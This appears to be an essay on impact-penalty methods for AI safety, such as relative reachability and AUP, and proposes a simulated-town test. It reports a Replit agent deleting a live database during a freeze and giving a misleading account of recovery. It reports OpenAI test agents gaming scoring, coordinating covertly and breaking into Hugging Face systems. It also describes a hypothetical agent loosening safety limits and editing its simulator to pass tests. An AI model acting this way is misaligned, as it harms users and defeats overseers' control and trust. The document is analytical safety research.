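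Even so, the model is a reason to be careful with small tests. If danger comes from competence, researchers who test a penalty on weak agents should expect little danger in those tests. The March paper warns that a method may look effective in one study and fail under harder conditions.

Its example is a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Many outages happen because protective systems shut equipment down when sensor readings cross a limit. The agent loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. A person could reverse both changes until the day of a blackout, so RR might penalize them very little unless the agent's model predicted the blackout.

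The paper's last theorem is more encouraging, showing that however little information the designer provides, some objective and degree of constraint will make the agent do better than an uninformed one, as long as some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The constraint keeps the agent's behavior close to the harmless uninformed policies. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to find a suitable constraint, and designers face the same difficulty with a penalty weight.

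### A deleted database and a break-in

Recent AI agents have caused damage outside toy worlds. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes (Fortune, 2025). The agent told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually.

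A year later, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. The agents had begun by looking for ways around the test's scoring, and many believed their tasks were impossible.

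The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that the agents gained access to a cluster of OpenAI's computers and obtained secret credentials. OpenAI's report covers about two months of activity, but the company limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack. This leaves less independent evidence about how the behavior developed.

None of these accounts gives an impact score for either incident, so the following comparison is an inference from the formulas:

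| Measure | Deleted database | Break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease-only RR | High if the agent's model leaves out the possibility of recovery, low if it includes it | Low, because stolen access adds to the agent's options |
| Absolute AUP | A change in any goal that depends on the data | A gain in access, though perhaps a small one for each agent |
| People's options | A loss until Lemkin recovered the data | A loss of control over who could use the companies' systems |

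In the database case, the penalty depends on what the agent believes. If the agent really predicted that nobody could restore the data, RR would have discouraged the deletion more than an accurate prediction would. But if it didn't foresee that its command would delete the database, no penalty based on its predictions would have helped. The penalty also doesn't account for the freeze. A change the agent could easily undo would incur almost no penalty, even though Lemkin had a good reason to want no changes at all.

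Simpler safeguards seem better suited to this kind of mistake. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was separating test databases from live ones, and NDTV reported him saying that users could restore backups with one click. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes a standard for connecting AI systems to tools, under which a provider can mark a tool as destructive. The label is only advisory, but another system, Progent, enforces limits by giving each use of a tool only the permissions it needs.

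The break-in is closer to the older worry that agents will seek power. The agents were only trying to pass a test, but they gained access to other people's computers, which is the kind of behavior Omohundro expected.

The number of agents could keep even an absolute penalty low. If any one of the 700 had stopped, the others would probably have continued, so a penalty comparing the outcome with what would have happened without that agent's last action might be close to zero. The sum of all 700 penalties could still be small even if the agents' joint effect was large. Designers could treat the whole group as one agent, but only if they knew that the agents were working together, and OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

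The incident supports the idea that a narrow objective can lead to serious harm, but it doesn't test a penalty. It is also weak evidence about how ordinary agents behave, because OpenAI had asked these agents to find security weaknesses and reduced their safeguards to measure their abilities.

### A direct test

A better test would include both small damage and disempowerment in the same world. For example, an agent delivering parcels in a simulated town could save time by cutting through gardens and breaking pots. It could also take over the town's power supply to run many more delivery vehicles, so disempowering people would earn far more reward than breaking things.

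Several people would live in the town, each with goals hidden from both the agent and its penalty. They could repair the damage, find another source of power, switch the agent off or ask it to stop. The town would also need some large beneficial changes, such as a bridge that everyone could use. Otherwise, a penalty could score well by discouraging every large change.

The researchers would judge the agent by what these people lost. Because they wrote the people's goals, they could calculate the baseline and orthogonal values and place each kind of agent on the η scale. They should also count how many goals the people could still achieve. An agent that fed everyone well but made every decision for them might do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The researchers should report each person's losses separately, because helping one person can take power from another, the problem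 named in the title of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025).

The researchers would choose the penalty weight using only levels with breakable pots, then keep it fixed when the agent gained access to the power supply. This would show whether a penalty that prevents small accidents also prevents larger ones. Repeating the test with several descriptions of the same town would show whether the result depends on how the designer counts states, as it did in the 20-state example.

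A later version could use language-model agents in a simulated office with databases, passwords and colleagues. The existing tool ToolEmu has a language model imitate the software that an agent uses, so risky actions have no real consequences. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) shows how to estimate an agent's power from its behavior without choosing a goal for it. Researchers could compare that estimate with people's losses to see how often the agent gains power by making people worse off.

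Researchers should also vary how well the agent plans. An agent that looks five steps ahead might never discover that the power supply is useful, while one that looks fifty steps ahead might find a way to take it without raising its impact score. If people lost little with the first agent and far more with the second, but the impact score barely changed, the researchers would have found a penalty that works for broken pots but doesn't stop an agent from taking the power supply.
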